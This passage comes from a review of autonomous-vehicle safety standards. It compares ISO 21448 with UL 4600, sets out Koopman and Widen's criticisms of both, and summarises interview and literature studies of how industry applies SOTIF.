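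Some of these constraints are legal. One manufacturer programmed its driver assistance system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that such behaviour reduces rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. They argue that the risk would still seem unreasonable, because the manufacturer would have automated a traffic violation.

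Constraints can also protect particular groups that developers might overlook when they compare average risks. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 fire department incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. They acknowledge that the district is one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, so the cluster does not by itself show that robotaxis behaved worse there.

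A driverless car must also cope with surprises that a human driver would otherwise handle. If heavy rain begins on a day with a sunny forecast, the car has to recognise that it has left its ODD and respond safely. This is hard for a learned detector that was not trained on the relevant cue. It might identify yellow tape at an emergency scene as a thin strip of plastic without recognising that the tape means "keep out".

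ISO 21448 arguably already allows for much of this. Developers define a driving policy under Clause 5, and they can include traffic law and rules for emergency vehicles in it. Their hazard analysis has to look beyond the ODD, and the definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral standards. Koopman and Widen accept that people could stretch the existing terms in this way, but they don't expect companies focused on compliance to do so. Their scepticism seems justified for harmless violations. A car that rolls through a stop sign on an empty road injures nobody, so engineers who look only for possible injuries may drop that scenario from the analysis.

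The alternative is also difficult because constraints can conflict. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because the software prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Koopman and Widen suggest a rule that a car should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with active lights and sirens is nearby. Developers would still have to decide what the car should do if the only space outside those lanes is a pavement full of people. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as a starting point for discussion and do not say how to settle such conflicts.

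### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, which Koopman helped to write. It centres on a safety case for the whole vehicle. It does not apply to an ordinary car's AEB, but a robotaxi company could use it together with ISO 21448. Koopman and Widen's comparison shows these differences:

| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses considered | injury to people | also damage to property or the environment, and harm to animals |
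| Overall risk | no explicit requirement to add up the risks | adding up all the vehicle's risks is highly recommended |
| State of knowledge at release | developers have shown that the risk is acceptable | developers expect acceptable risk but may still be quite uncertain |
| After release | monitoring under Clause 13 | safety performance indicators and feedback from the field |

Adding up the risks helps identify a car that just meets a separate limit for each of ten hazards but is too dangerous overall. The performance indicators address surprises more directly. For example, a company might track how many closed lanes its cars enter per 1,000 closures and investigate when the number exceeds the one assumed in the safety case. UL 4600 also contains long lists of "prompt elements", topics that developers should consider, including unusual conditions in the ODD. The lists cannot cover everything,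 but they make it harder to leave out a known problem without anyone noticing.

UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment of the safety case. This partly addresses the concern about companies choosing convenient interpretations, since an assessor who is not responsible for the launch date has less reason to accept them. But the company still defines "safe" in its own safety case, so two conforming vehicles can differ in safety. Koopman and Widen also criticise UL 4600 for defining a safety case in terms of a "given environment", and want the definition to cover vehicles that leave it. An assessor also cannot supply a missing specification or an interface that an end-to-end model lacks.

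### Studies of industrial practice

*Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) is based on interviews with practitioners about using critical scenarios in testing, which is part of the work ISO 21448 requires. As noted earlier, *In the Driver's Seat* reports that there is no established rule for when to stop adding scenarios. This fits the first criticism, because the standard requires sufficient coverage but leaves the developer to decide what is sufficient.

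Heyn et al. (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, including two academics. The interviewees' companies worked in fields such as car making and telecommunications. The researchers discussed their conclusions with 13 project members, but three of these had already been interviewed, so this check was not fully independent. The study can identify difficulties, but it can't show how common they are among car makers because it interviewed only ten people, from more than one industry.

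Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, report that companies often exclude AI components that have no integrity level from rigorous safety evaluation. They give no survey data to support this claim, but if it is true, some companies omit part of the SOTIF analysis.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) examined 51 research papers and found that their acknowledged limitations included validation, data quality, simulation and the scope of the proposed methods. A paper can show that a method works on its own example, and interviews can reveal where engineers struggle, but neither shows whether following the standard makes cars safer. Researchers would need field data on comparable systems whose developers followed the standard to different degrees.
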